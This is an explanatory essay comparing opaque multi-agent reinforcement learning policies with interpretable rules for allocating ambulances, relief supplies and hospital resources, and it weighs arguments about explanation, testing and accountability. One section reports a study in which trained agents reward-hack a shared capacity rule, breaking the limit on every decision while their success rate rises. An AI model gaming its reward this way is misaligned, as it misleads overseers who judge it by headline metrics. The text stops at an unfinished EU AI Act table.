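# Black-box multi-agent reinforcement learning and interpretable policies in high-stakes allocation

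## What are learned multi-agent allocation policies, and what makes a policy interpretable?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several decision-makers, or agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent learns a policy, which is a rule that maps what the agent observes to an action. Researchers have applied MARL to traffic signals, warehouse robots and the positioning of ambulances. Some of these problems involve allocation, which means deciding who or what receives a scarce resource such as an ambulance, a ventilator or a housing place.

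In most recent work the policy is a deep neural network, called a black box because no person can follow its long chain of arithmetic from observation to action. An interpretable policy's own computation is simple enough for a person to follow, as in a small decision tree or a points score. The difference matters most to the operator, the dispatcher or clinician who has to accept, change or reject a recommendation and may have to answer for it afterwards. Much of the evidence for choosing between the two kinds of policy comes from benchmark games, simulated traffic signals and medical models with a single planner, so it applies to real dispatch rooms only by analogy.

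### Ambulances waiting for calls

Emergency dispatchers usually send the nearest free ambulance, so the main decision is where idle ambulances wait. Each departure leaves a gap in the city's coverage, which the remaining crews can close by moving between waiting points (depots). Sivagnanam, Pettet and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Coordination for Emergency Responder Stationing*, using data from Nashville and Seattle. In their Nashville setting, each decision has on the order of $10^{33}$ possible allocations, far too many to list and compare.

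A simplified version treats each crew as an agent. (In the system that Sivagnanam and colleagues built, the learning agents are a planner for the whole city and a planner for each region, and these planners move the crews.) The state at any moment consists of where every ambulance is, which calls are waiting, and how many calls each district can expect in the next hour. A crew's observation is the part of the state it can see, perhaps only its own position and the demand nearby. Its action is to stay put or drive to another depot. After each call, all the crews receive the same reward, the negative of the response time, so a faster response earns a higher reward.

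The agent should maximise the return, which is the total reward over an episode, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. An agent that maximised only the next reward would leave a district without cover to reach one call quickly. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and response times of 6, 10 and 8 minutes, the return is $-6 - 0.9 \times 10 - 0.81 \times 8 = -21.48$.

### The Markov game

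The standard formal model for several agents is the Markov game. In the notation of Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *MAVIPER*, a method for training decision trees for teams of agents, a game for $N$ agents has these parts:

- a set of states $\mathcal{S}$;
- for each agent $i$, a set of actions $\mathcal{A}_i$ and a set of observations $\mathcal{O}_i$;
- a transition function $P$, which gives the probability of each next state once all the agents have acted;
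- for each agent, a reward function $r_i$;
- for each agent, a policy $\pi_i : \mathcal{O}_i \to \mathcal{A}_i$.

Agent $i$ tries to maximise its expected return, $R_i = \sum_t \gamma^t r_i^t$. Different agents' rewards may conflict, as they do for attackers and defenders of a computer network. When all agents share one reward, as the ambulance crews do, the game is cooperative, and researchers often call it a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP.

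The arrow from $\mathcal{O}_i$ to $\mathcal{A}_i$ is a simplification, because a good action can also depend on past observations. For example, a crew may remember that a neighbouring ambulance left ten minutes ago, which its current screen may not show. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, points out that policies which use only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the whole history. Many neural policies therefore keep a running memory, which a reader of the policy would also have to track.

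Memory also makes exhaustive search infeasible. Amato estimates that an agent with $|\mathcal{A}_i|$ actions, $|\mathcal{O}_i|$ observations and a horizon of $H$ steps has roughly $|\mathcal{A}_i|^{|\mathcal{O}_i|^H}$ possible policies. An agent with two actions, two observations and five steps has $2^{32}$ policies, about four billion, and two such agents have about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ joint policies. Learning methods instead sample from experience and approximate.

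What they approximate, mostly, is value. The value function $V_i^{\pi}(s)$ is the return agent $i$ can expect from state $s$ onwards if everyone follows the current policies $\pi = (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_N)$:

$$V_i^{\pi}(s) = r_i + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V_i^{\pi}(s')\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the states that could come next, weighted by their probabilities under $P$ when every agent follows its policy. In words, the value is the reward now plus the discounted value of wherever the system lands next. The Q-function gives the same expectation for the case where the agents first take some particular set of actions and only then go back to their policies:

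$$Q_i^{\pi}(s, a_1, \dots, a_N) = r_i + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V_i^{\pi}(s') \,\big|\, a_1, \dots, a_N\big]$$

The vertical bar means "given". A learner can use Q-values to compare actions, but the formula takes every agent's action as input. Suppose two crews, A and B, wait at the same depot while the north of the city has no cover. If exactly one of them drives north, the expected return is $-20$. If both stay it is $-30$, and if both go it is $-31$. Whether A should drive north therefore depends on what B does at the same moment.

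### Training together, acting apart

Crews A and B learn at the same time, so the same move by A earns different rewards from week to week for reasons A cannot see. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) describe this problem of a changing environment in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, and prove for a simple case that the learning signal degrades quickly as agents are added. In that case, $N$ agents each pick one of two actions at random and earn a reward only if all of them pick the same one. The chance that a single trial nudges the policies in the right direction is proportional to $0.5^N$, so each extra agent halves it.

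Their remedy relies on the fact that once a learner knows the actions of *all* the agents, the probabilities of the next state no longer depend on the agents' changing policies. The learner is therefore given full information during training. This approach is called centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE), and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the dominant paradigm in cooperative MARL. In its most common form, a network called the critic estimates values from the full state or from all agents' observations and actions. These estimates guide the training of separate policy networks, called actors, each of which receives only its own agent's observations. Only the actors are used at deployment. Amato remarks that nobody has formally defined CTDE. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that training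 usually takes place in a simulator, since the full state of a real city is not available.

Three CTDE algorithms recur throughout this literature:

- **MADDPG**, the method of Lowe and colleagues, gives each agent its own centralised critic, so the agents can have different or even opposed rewards. Amato reports that few people still use it, though its centralised critic has spread widely.
- **QMIX**, from Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, learns a Q-value for each agent and mixes these into a team value that can never fall when an individual value rises. Each agent can then pick its own best action and the team gets its best joint action.
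- **MAPPO**, which Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) tested in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, takes a popular single-agent algorithm that limits how far a policy can move in one update, and adds a value function that sees global information during training only.

QMIX is convenient, but Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot exactly represent cases where one agent's best action depends on what another does at the same time step. The two crews considering the north depot are in this situation, so QMIX can only approximate the values of their joint actions.

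### Where the opacity comes from

The most obvious reason these policies are hard to interpret is their size. Milani and colleagues describe networks with "thousands to millions of parameters", and no single parameter stands for anything a dispatcher would recognise. Chen, Milani and colleagues (2025), in *Making Teams and Influencing Agents*, add that complex state spaces and long time horizons make the behaviour hard to predict and verify. For example, a policy may send an ambulance away from a busy district because it has learned to prepare for calls likely to come an hour later, but the recommendation doesn't show this reason.

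Both of these difficulties can also arise with a single agent, but another is specific to teams. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, observe that each agent's policy governs only its local behaviour, possibly without information about what the others are doing, so cooperation is hard to infer from records of what each agent did. An order to leave the busy district can look like a mistake to someone who doesn't know that another crew is about to arrive there. CTDE probably makes this worse, because the critic, the only component that took the whole team into account, is no longer available when the system runs.

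### A policy that fits on a card

A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions. Each internal node compares one feature of the observation with a threshold, and each end point, or leaf, names an action. Here is an invented tree of depth two for one ambulance crew:

```
Is the nearest other free crew more than 8 minutes away?
  yes: Does this district expect more than 2 calls an hour?
         yes: stay
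         no:  move to the central depot
  no:  Is the north depot empty?
         yes: move to the north depot
         no:  stay
```

A crew that is 11 minutes from its nearest free colleague, in a district expecting 1.4 calls an hour, moves to the central depot. Anyone can check this decision in a few seconds and see what would have changed it. Milani and colleagues show a learned tree of the same depth, from a simulated navigation game, that sends an agent towards one of several landmarks. But a tree of depth $d$ can have $2^d$ leaves, so their maximum depth of six allows 64, though any one decision still takes at most six comparisons.

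The ambulance tree has a flaw that isn't obvious from reading one copy. If two crews wait close together and both follow it, both find the north depot empty and drive north, so the team acts foolishly even though each policy is easy to read. Small trees remove the opacity that comes from size, but understanding the team still requires reading several trees together.

### Readable policies and explanations after the fact

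The other way to deal with a black-box policy is to keep using it and add a post-hoc explanation, an account of its behaviour produced by a separate method after training. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Lipton distinguished transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else we can learn from it. Research on reinforcement learning has kept this distinction. For example, *TREX* (2026) contrasts "intrinsic" methods, which restrict the policy to structures people can read, with post-hoc methods, which are applied to an opaque policy.

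Boggess and colleagues use a post-hoc method. It takes records of trained agents at work, produces a diagram showing which tasks came before others and which agents did them, and generates plain-language answers to questions. For example, the answer to a question about when two robots complete task C might be that task A must come first and that task B may have to. The method leaves the robots' networks unchanged.

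Explaining a black-box policy's decisions afterward is attractive because it doesn't reduce performance, but the explanation may not match the computation that produced the decision. Lipton describes a system in which one model selected a game-player's actions and a second was trained to produce commentary like that of human players. The commentary could sound plausible without describing why the first model acted as it did. Critics of black-box models argue that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models instead.

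A decision tree can be an interpretable policy or a post-hoc explanation, depending on how it is used. Engineers often obtain a tree by distillation, training it to imitate a neural policy. If the tree then replaces the network, it is an interpretable policy and should be judged by how well it performs. If the network keeps making the decisions and the tree only helps explain them, the tree is a post-hoc explanation. It should then be judged primarily by its fidelity, the share of situations in which it picks the same action as the network. Milani and colleagues state that they intend to deploy their trees, so they evaluate them by performance.

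### What "interpretable" means

Lipton split transparency into three properties. They come from work on prediction models, but they carry over to policies without much strain.

**Simulatability**, the strictest criterion, requires that a person be able to step through every calculation from the model's inputs to its output in reasonable time. The depth-two tree easily meets this criterion.

**Decomposability** means that every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own. The ambulance tree is also decomposable, because minutes and calls per hour mean something to a dispatcher. If the first question were instead "is component 3 of the compressed demand forecast above 0.41?", a person could still work out the answer by hand but would no longer know what it was about.

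**Algorithmic transparency**, in Lipton's sense, concerns the training procedure, such as whether one can prove that it converges to a unique solution. Deep learning offers no such guarantee, and even a short decision tree distilled from a deep network seems to have the same problem.

Later authors use these terms differently. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) applies "algorithmic transparency" to the steps a model goes through to produce its output, so the distilled tree qualifies. Milani and colleagues take the same term to mean being verifiable. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) nests the three, so every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent, which rules out the case of the compressed forecast by definition.

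Interpretability has no accepted definition. Lipton said so in 2016, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls it "an ill-defined concept". The common assumption that trees are interpretable and networks are opaque is not safe. User studies tend to favour trees over models built from equations, but Lipton argues that a very deep tree can be less transparent than a compact network. Anyone who claims that a policy is interpretable therefore needs to say in what sense and, preferably, measure it.

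Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) proposed one in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They divide simulatability into how hard it is to work out a single action and how hard it is to read the whole policy. They measure the first by computing time per action and the second by the policy's size in bytes. Before measuring, they rewrite every policy as plain step-by-step code, because otherwise efficient software makes policies of the same type but very different sizes look equally simple. Both measures are proxies for human effort, and computing time is at best a rough guide to how long a person would take. Still, the division matches a practical difference between users, since a dispatcher with a call waiting needs to follow only one path through the tree, while an auditor who must approve the policy before it is used has to read all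 of it.

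## What do deep multi-agent policies gain over simpler rules?

A policy nobody can interpret might be worth accepting if it allocates better than a rule short enough to fit on a card. Several studies report that deep multi-agent policies do, but the size of the gain depends heavily on which rule the researchers chose for comparison, and nearly all the tests took place in simulators.

### Splitting a city into regions

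The best argument for learning is the size of the problem. Nashville, for example, has $10^{33}$ possible allocations. Letting every ambulance plan for itself makes the problem small, but then each has to guess what the others will do. As a compromise, *Hierarchical Planning for Resource Allocation in Emergency Response Systems* (Pettet, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, 2021) divides the city into regions.

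Their worked example has 20 ambulances and 30 depots that hold one ambulance each, which gives $30!/10! \approx 7.3 \times 10^{25}$ possible assignments. Splitting the area into five equal regions gives each region four ambulances and six depots. Each region then has $6!/2! = 360$ possible assignments, so the regional planners consider 1,800 in total. They consider fewer assignments because they ignore interactions between regions. Since one region can run short while its neighbour has ambulances to spare, a high-level planner moves ambulances between regions.

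Within each region, Pettet and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures from the current situation and picks the move that does best in those simulations. The search starts only when a decision is due and takes about three minutes in Nashville, where the average response time is 4.8 minutes.

Sivagnanam and colleagues kept the regions in their 2024 system but replaced both levels of planning with neural networks, which do their simulating in advance, during training. The system then works as follows:

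1. When an ambulance leaves on a call, the region's network receives the time each ambulance would need to reach each depot, and the number of calls expected near each depot.
2. The network gives every ambulance–depot pair a score. A standard matching algorithm turns the scores into an assignment with at most one ambulance per depot.
3. When the demand forecast changes, a city-wide network receives each region's expected calls and current number of ambulances, and outputs each region's share of the fleet. Another standard algorithm picks which ambulances move, keeping their total driving time as low as possible.

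The city-wide network is harder to train because the response time to a single call is a poor measure of how well the whole fleet was spread out. Sivagnanam and colleagues therefore base its reward on the regional critics' value estimates, weighted by expected calls. A person could check the matching steps but not how the scores were produced.

### Seconds saved in Nashville and Seattle

The team trained the networks on 50 simulated sequences of Nashville incidents and tested them on ten others, each covering 11 days and about 1,900 calls. A decision took 0.22 seconds on average. Response times were 5 seconds shorter than with tree search when the city was divided into five regions and 13 seconds shorter with seven, a reduction of roughly 2% to 5%. In Seattle they were about 10 seconds shorter. With six regions, the difference was not statistically significant for two of the three Nashville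 fleet sizes. Sivagnanam and colleagues describe faster decisions as the main advantage over tree search.

Simple rules are fast too, though. The study included three:

- The **static** rule never moves ambulances from their original depots, which is close to what many services do.
- The **greedy** rule fills the depots with the most expected calls nearby, with as little driving as possible. It takes 0.10 seconds.
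- The **p-median** rule minimises the average distance between demand and the nearest ambulance, with a penalty for giving one ambulance too much to cover. It takes 0.20 seconds.

Only shorter response times could justify choosing the networks over these rules. In Nashville, the networks beat all three rules in all nine combinations of region count and fleet size. In Seattle, they beat the static rule every time, but their advantages over the greedy and p-median rules were each not significant in three of the nine combinations. With only ten test sequences, the comparison could have missed a real difference.

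The greedy and p-median rules are reasonable baselines, but the networks got more tuning. For each region, the team searched through network designs until one beat tree search. The high-level planner used with the rules also reconsidered the regional split after every call, while the learned planner did so only when the forecast changed. The paper reports that replanning only when the forecast changes works better, so part of the networks' advantage may come from this schedule, which could also be used with the rules.

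Deep learning alone doesn't explain the gain either. An earlier deep reinforcement learning method, adapted to use the same regions, had response times about 50% longer than the new system's. The new system's own network was 66 seconds slower when it treated the whole city as one region. Dividing the problem well seems to matter at least as much as using a neural network.

Later ambulance research has not settled on multi-agent learning. In *Optimization-Augmented Machine Learning for Vehicle Operations in Emergency Medical Services*, Rautenstrauß and Schiffer (2025) use one central system in which a learned model sets the parameters of an optimisation problem and a solver computes the decision. They trained it to imitate the decisions that would have been best if all the calls had been known in advance. In simulations based on San Francisco's 911 data, it cut mean response time by up to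 30% compared with the fairly basic rules of current practice. The system is also allowed to send an ambulance other than the nearest, which the Nashville planners are not. *Policies for the Operation of an Ambulance Fleet under Uncertainty* (2026) uses explicit optimisation and a measure of how prepared the fleet is for the next calls, without deep learning.

### Relief centres that cannot see the disaster's course

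In disaster relief, decisions are less urgent but information is worse. *CoRe-MARL* (Chowdhury, Prapti and colleagues, 2026) simulates six relief centres sharing perishable supplies over 20 days. Each day, every centre divides its stock among local people, a reserve and shipments to the other five. Supplies keep for seven days, and shipments take one to four.

Each centre observes its own stock, demand and deliveries, and the share of demand that every centre met the day before. It does not observe the other centres' stocks, or whether the disruption will fade, worsen or return. Each policy therefore includes a recurrent network as memory, so three days of steadily rising demand can lead to a different allocation from a sudden jump to the same level.

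The centres trained together with MAPPO and shared this daily reward:

$$R_t = 2\,q_t^{\min} - 3\,E_t - 4\max(0,\ 0.6 - Q_t)$$

Here $q_t^{\min}$ is the share of demand met at the worst-served centre, $E_t$ is the service gap (the average distance of the centres' shares from their mean), and $Q_t$ is the share of total demand met. $Q_t$ affects the reward directly only when it drops below 60%.

Chowdhury and colleagues compared MAPPO with four alternatives. Under local-only operation, centres never share. Uniform sharing splits what is left after local service equally among the other centres, while need-proportional sharing gives more to those that met the least demand the day before. IPPO trains the same kind of recurrent network as MAPPO, but each centre's critic receives only local information. They tested the methods on 20 new synthetic disruptions and on a simulated version of Hurricane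 Ian, which struck Florida in 2022.

| Policy | Synthetic: total demand met | Synthetic: worst centre | Synthetic: service gap | Ian: total demand met | Ian: worst centre | Ian: service gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local-only | 66.9% | 23.7% | 0.264 | 72.6% | 27.6% | 0.245 |
| Uniform sharing | 69.8% | 34.2% | 0.213 | 74.9% | 41.9% | 0.177 |
| Need-proportional | 69.9% | 32.1% | 0.220 | 74.6% | 35.3% | 0.203 |
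| IPPO | 56.0% | 27.7% | 0.180 | 63.0% | 35.8% | 0.145 |
| MAPPO | 62.8% | 35.6% | 0.177 | 68.6% | 45.4% | 0.126 |

MAPPO produced the most even service, but it met less of the total demand than having no sharing between centres. On the synthetic tests, it served the worst-served centre slightly better than uniform sharing did, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the Ian simulation, the difference was larger and significant. MAPPO's advantage was greatest when a disruption worsened over time, but uniform sharing did better for the worst-served centre after a quick recovery.

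MAPPO's lower total is roughly what one would expect from its reward. MAPPO was better at avoiding very bad days. The reported averages imply a mean daily shortfall below the 60% line of about 4.9 percentage points on the synthetic tests, compared with 6.0 for uniform sharing. An agency that cares mainly about the total amount delivered would still do better with either sharing rule.

Both rules were also at a disadvantage because they ship only what is left after serving local people, whereas the learned policy can ship supplies that local people need. In the Ian simulation, MAPPO raised service in Charlotte County, the worst hit, from 35% under local-only operation to 55%. Service in Lee County fell from 92% to 77%, compared with 86% under the sharing rules. A simple rule that sent a fixed share of stock to the worst-served centre could also ship supplies needed locally, but Chowdhury and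 colleagues did not test one. They also did not train a version of the learned policy without memory, so the recurrent network's contribution is unknown.

The hurricane test is less realistic than its name suggests. It takes the timing of the disruption from county power-outage records and the severity from applications for federal assistance, but its supply figures come from a food bank network's records for 2018 to 2021. The policies worked on a pattern absent from their training, but the test doesn't establish how they would have performed in Florida.

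### A hospital where the rule kept up

In *Rule-based and reinforcement-learning policies for resource allocation in a pediatric echo lab*, Sun, Tierney and colleagues (2025) compared their learned policy with a stronger rule. Because a single central policy assigns rooms and sonographers to patients who need a heart ultrasound, the study can show whether deep reinforcement learning beats a good rule, but not whether a team of learned policies does.

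Researchers built a simulator from one week of records for 184 patients at a Stanford children's hospital. They first compared four fixed rules and twenty variants of two reservation schemes. One of the best rules serves patients who arrived on time, then late arrivals, then early ones, starting with whoever has waited longest in each group. The researchers then trained a deep network over 30,000 simulated days.

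Over 365 test days, average waiting times were similar under the network and the best rules, but the network had a larger backlog penalty after the 5 p.m. closing time. Given the same situations, the network and one of these rules made identical choices on more than 80% of days. The reservation scheme closest to the hospital's current practice had longer waits than any of the four fixed rules. In this simulator, a simple rule was therefore enough to improve on current practice, and deep learning added no further improvement.

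When Sun and colleagues cut the number of rooms and staff, which should make planning matter more, the network did worse than the best rules. This makes it less likely that the laboratory, with seven rooms and 38 appointments a day, was just too small for planning to help much. The training may be at fault, since the reward counted waiting patients instead of minutes waited and the results come from a single training run. The team also had too little data to check the simulator's waiting times against the hospital's. The result is therefore weak evidence against deep learning, but it shows how much researchers can miss by comparing a network only with current practice.

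### What runs outside the simulator

Field evidence comes mainly from ride-hailing, where a bad match means a few lost minutes or a lost fare. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the Chinese company DiDi has deployed a dispatcher that uses reinforcement learning to estimate the long-run value of each match, then makes the matches with a conventional algorithm. In a two-week trial in five cities, the company switched between this dispatcher and its existing one every three hours. Driver income rose by 1.342%, mostly in the larger cities, while the smallest markets saw no gain or a slight loss. According to the survey, the gain was modest because the existing matcher was already strong. Ambulance and relief studies lack field trials like this one against a well-tuned baseline.

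DiDi has since put a more opaque system into production. *GenMatch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a single neural network that takes all the waiting orders and available drivers and generates all the matches, replacing the separate steps of prediction, valuation and matching. It reports consistent improvements over competing methods in live trials in DiDi's international markets. So companies deploy black-box allocation at scale, but GenMatch is not an example of MARL, because it is one central model that learns from records of past trips.

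Multi-agent dispatch methods also exist for ride-hailing, but their tests tend to be more limited. *One Step is Enough* (2025), for example, trains its policies on half an hour of recorded Manhattan trips and tests them on trips from the following day.

Judging by the published research on ambulances, emergency responders and ride-hailing, no deep multi-agent policy is running a high-stakes allocation in the field. An agency could be using one without having published anything about it, but then outsiders couldn't compare it with the rule it replaced.

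## Why might an opaque allocation policy be a liability?

Critics of opaque models have mostly focused on prediction, because courts, lenders and hospitals were using opaque prediction models well before anyone applied multi-agent reinforcement learning to ambulance planning. In the best-known critique, published in 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models from the start instead of trying to explain black boxes. Her main example was COMPAS, a commercial score that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again.

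Rudin's first premise is that interpretable models can often match black boxes in accuracy, at least on data with meaningful features. Her second is that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful, because a perfect one would be a copy of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user doesn't know which. Even a correct explanation may leave out most of what the model does. Black boxes are also hard to combine with outside facts. For example, a judge who can't tell whether a score already counts the seriousness of the current offence doesn't know whether to adjust for it. Finally, complicated models make mistakes more likely. COMPAS takes more than a hundred inputs, and one mistyped answer can change a score without anyone noticing.

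The rule she proposed is conditional: for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well.

A short points score predicts rearrest well, but this is weak evidence that a short decision tree can station ambulances well. Researchers can compare two rearrest models case by case, because each defendant is either arrested later or isn't. An ambulance's move has no right answer of this kind, because its value depends on later calls and on what the other crews do.

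The premise about faithfulness is stronger when a policy makes repeated decisions. If an explanation matches the policy on 90% of decisions and its errors are independent, the chance that it is right about all ten decisions in a shift is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. The point about outside facts applies almost unchanged, since a dispatcher who knows that a bridge is closed needs to know whether the policy's travel times already allow for it.

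But readability is less useful in a sequential problem. A decision tree that sends a crew north whenever the north depot is empty shows what the crew will do. It doesn't show whether that is a good idea, because that depends on future calls and the rest of the fleet, which the tree leaves out.

### Knowing when to override

An operator with an unexplained recommendation has little to go on except whether it looks odd. Unfortunately, a learned policy can only improve on a simple rule where it departs from it, so its best recommendations may look as odd as its worst. An operator who rejects everything surprising throws away the gain, and one who accepts everything isn't overseeing anything. (Whether explanations help people tell the two apart is a question for experiments.)

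*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a review of the medical debate, finds the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but not the case against all medical AI that lacks explanations. One reason may be that a doctor who doubts an unexplained scan reading can often order another test. A dispatcher has no similar way to check where an ambulance should wait, and will never see what would have happened if it had waited elsewhere.

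Overriding is harder still with a team of agents. In the earlier example, crews A and B are waiting at one depot while the north has no cover, and the return is best if exactly one of them goes. The policies send A and keep B where it is. A's order makes sense only because B is staying. "The north has no cover" is a true explanation of the order, but it would justify sending B equally well, and sending both is the worst outcome.

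If the dispatcher cancels A's move for a good local reason, B's order still stands and the north stays uncovered. Sending B in A's place would have avoided this, but the dispatcher couldn't have learned that from the explanation of A's order. Even if each policy is a readable tree, the operator needs to understand the joint plan and be able to change it.

### The case for testing instead

The philosopher Alex John London, also writing in 2019, rejected the general demand for explanation in medicine. He argued that engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know most of the relevant causes, but doctors often don't. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't certain why lithium steadies mood. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a theory about how breast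 cancer recurs, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. A doctor's judgement is often opaque too. On this view, tested reliability is a better basis for trust than a plausible explanation, and preferring a less accurate model harms patients.

London's argument is persuasive about medicine, but it comes with conditions. He wanted regulators to limit each system to the tasks it had been validated for, with prospective trials against standard care and continued auditing afterwards. No published multi-agent policy for ambulances or disaster relief has passed a test like that, so his argument doesn't yet support deploying one.

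He was also writing mainly about diagnosis and prediction, where people broadly agree on what a correct answer is. Allocation also requires choosing whose need counts for more. Tests of the relief policies showed that sharing raised service in Charlotte County and lowered it in Lee County, but they can't show whether that exchange was fair.

Both sides draw support from a case that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. Models trained on hospital records gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of death than other patients. Asthmatic patients did die less often, but only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, so using the score to decide whom to send home would have been a dangerous mistake. The researchers preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and correct the weight on asthma. London replied that the prediction was correct as a forecast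 of death under standard care, and that the error lay in using it for another purpose, which people can also do with a transparent model.

He seems right about the source of the error, but somebody still had to notice it. In this case, the rule was visible in a readable model trained on the same data. Testing on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the prediction, because asthmatic patients there did die less often.

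### A capacity limit broken on every decision

Measurement worked better in a multi-agent case. *VERA* (Yin, Li and colleagues, September 2026) trained teams of agents that share limited capacity. Each agent's network predicts five named quantities, such as the time left before a deadline and the load on the chosen server, and uses them with its other internal signals to pick an action. During training, a simulator calculates the true values, so the predictions can be checked and can partly explain why an action is feasible.

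A separate credit method scores eight candidate actions for each agent while holding the other agents' requests fixed, and rewards the agent for choosing one that scores above the average of the eight. In a simulated network of satellites and drones, the full system completed 56.0% of tasks, compared with 47.3% for the strongest baseline trained on the same reward. It chose a server it could not reach, or would lose contact with too soon, in 0.5% of cases, compared with 52.7% for that baseline.

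The team then tried the method on a resource-allocation problem, using four versions of the intermediate quantities. One version was designed by hand, and the others were learned, random or left without fixed meanings. The choice made almost no difference:

| Training | Success rate | Decisions that broke the shared capacity limit |
|---|---|---|
| Without the credit method | 49.3% to 49.7% | 1.4% to 5.7% |
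| With the credit method | 63.5% | 100% |

In a hypothetical case, ten agents share 100 units and each asks for 8, which keeps the total within the limit. If one asks for 20, the total is only 92 and it gets all 20, so asking for more looks better as long as the others' requests stay fixed. If all ten ask for 20, the total is twice the limit, and the simulator scales the requests down so that each agent gets 10, which is still more than 8. An agent that then raises its request to 30 would get about 14, leaving less for the others. If the penalty for exceeding the limit is the same however large the excess, no agent has an incentive to lower its request.

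Yin and colleagues trace the failure to proportional sharing and a flat penalty. They call it reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in how it is calculated. They tried three repairs, but the violation rate stayed at 100% with each one.

An agency that looked only at the success rate would have chosen the policy that broke the limit every time. But the researchers found the problem by counting violations, without reading any policy, which supports London. Using named quantities didn't prevent the violations, since the hand-designed version failed exactly as the others did. An auditor who studied those quantities may also have learned little about the policy's reasons, because in the satellite network, setting them to zero changed the agents' choice of server in only 3.5% of cases.

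The case also supports critics of black boxes. The researchers could count violations because they already knew that capacity was limited, whereas nobody would have thought to count deaths among asthmatic patients who were sent home. A set of readable policies might also have revealed the problem, if every branch led to a request for nearly the maximum. This is speculation because nobody has tried it, and no single agent's tree would show the total across agents.

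### Conditions outside the tests

Engineers can test a black box only on the situations they generate, and good results in one new situation may not predict results in another. Yin and colleagues took the agents trained on the satellite network and changed the conditions without retraining. The agents' success rate did not fall under heavier load or when links failed, but it fell to 47.8% of its original level under a shorter deadline and to 46.3% with heavier tasks. Some of this drop was unavoidable because more tasks had become impossible, but an agency that had tested only load and link failures would not have expected it.

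The ambulance tree with four leaves covers every possible observation, so anyone can list what a crew will do in a flood or a blackout that no simulator produced. But people mostly care about outcomes, such as how long callers will wait, and the list doesn't show those. Checking outcomes still requires a model of the city, which may be wrong in exactly the conditions that matter. The small tree's advantage also shrinks as trees grow or start to use memory.

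### Formulas that everyone could read

Publishing an allocation rule should let the public debate its criteria and let affected people contest their own results. Two medical cases show how far a readable formula makes this possible.

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine used a points formula to decide which staff would receive the first Covid-19 vaccines. The formula counted factors including age and the infection rate in a person's job or department. Of the first 5,000 or so doses, only seven went to the hospital's roughly 1,300 residents, the doctors in training who were treating many of the Covid patients. Residents were young and had no fixed department, so they scored badly on both counts. They protested, and the hospital apologised and changed the plan.

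Anyone could follow the formula's arithmetic. The problem arose when the formula was applied to the actual list of staff, and counting the residents near the top of the ranking would have exposed it before the first injection. This is another reason to favour testing a policy over reading it. Still, once people saw the formula, they could work out within days why the residents had lost out, and it is hard to imagine them doing so with a neural network.

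The problem in the British case took longer to come to light. Since 2018, the UK has ranked many adults waiting for a liver by a transplant benefit score, calculated from 28 facts about the patient and the donor. The score is the patient's expected survival over the next five years with the liver, minus expected survival over the same period without it. Suppose a 30-year-old can expect to live 4.8 of those years with a transplant and 3.5 without, while a 65-year-old can expect 4.2 and 1.5. The younger patient scores 1.3 and the older one 2.7, so the older patient ranks higher even if the younger would gain decades after the fifth year.

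This feature became a public controversy in 2023, five years after the scheme began. In the same year, researchers reported that some of the formula's results for patients with cancer were medically implausible. Publishing the formula had prevented neither problem, and most patients could hardly have found them alone. But it let outsiders recalculate scores and say precisely what they objected to. The argument about age is also an argument about values. Someone could defend the five-year limit by arguing that longer forecasts rest on less data, and the two sides would at least be discussing the same rule.

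An agency with a black-box policy could still publish the reward, which is part of its criteria. A public meeting could, for example, debate the weights in the relief centres' reward without reading the network. But nobody could work out from these weights that Lee County would lose 15 percentage points of service. A resident who wanted to contest this loss would also need more than an account of the local centre's decisions, because the reason for the loss was a shortage in another county.

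### Who answers for the result

Opacity may also make it harder to assign responsibility. If an ambulance arrives late, the engineers can blame the operator for accepting the recommendation, and the operator can blame a policy that nobody understood. With several agents, it may be impossible to find a single faulty decision. In the capacity case, each agent's request looks reasonable given the others, but together the requests exceed the limit.

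This argument seems weaker than the others. Stanford's leaders at first blamed "the algorithm", even though it was a short formula written by people. An agency can name who approves the reward, who tests the policy and who may switch it off, whatever kind of model it uses. It is still hard to fairly blame an operator for accepting a bad recommendation if the system gave them no way to recognise it. Keeping a person in the loop mainly to take the blame does not solve the agency's problem.

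### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act turns several of these arguments into legal duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. Four of its articles matter most here:

| Article | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
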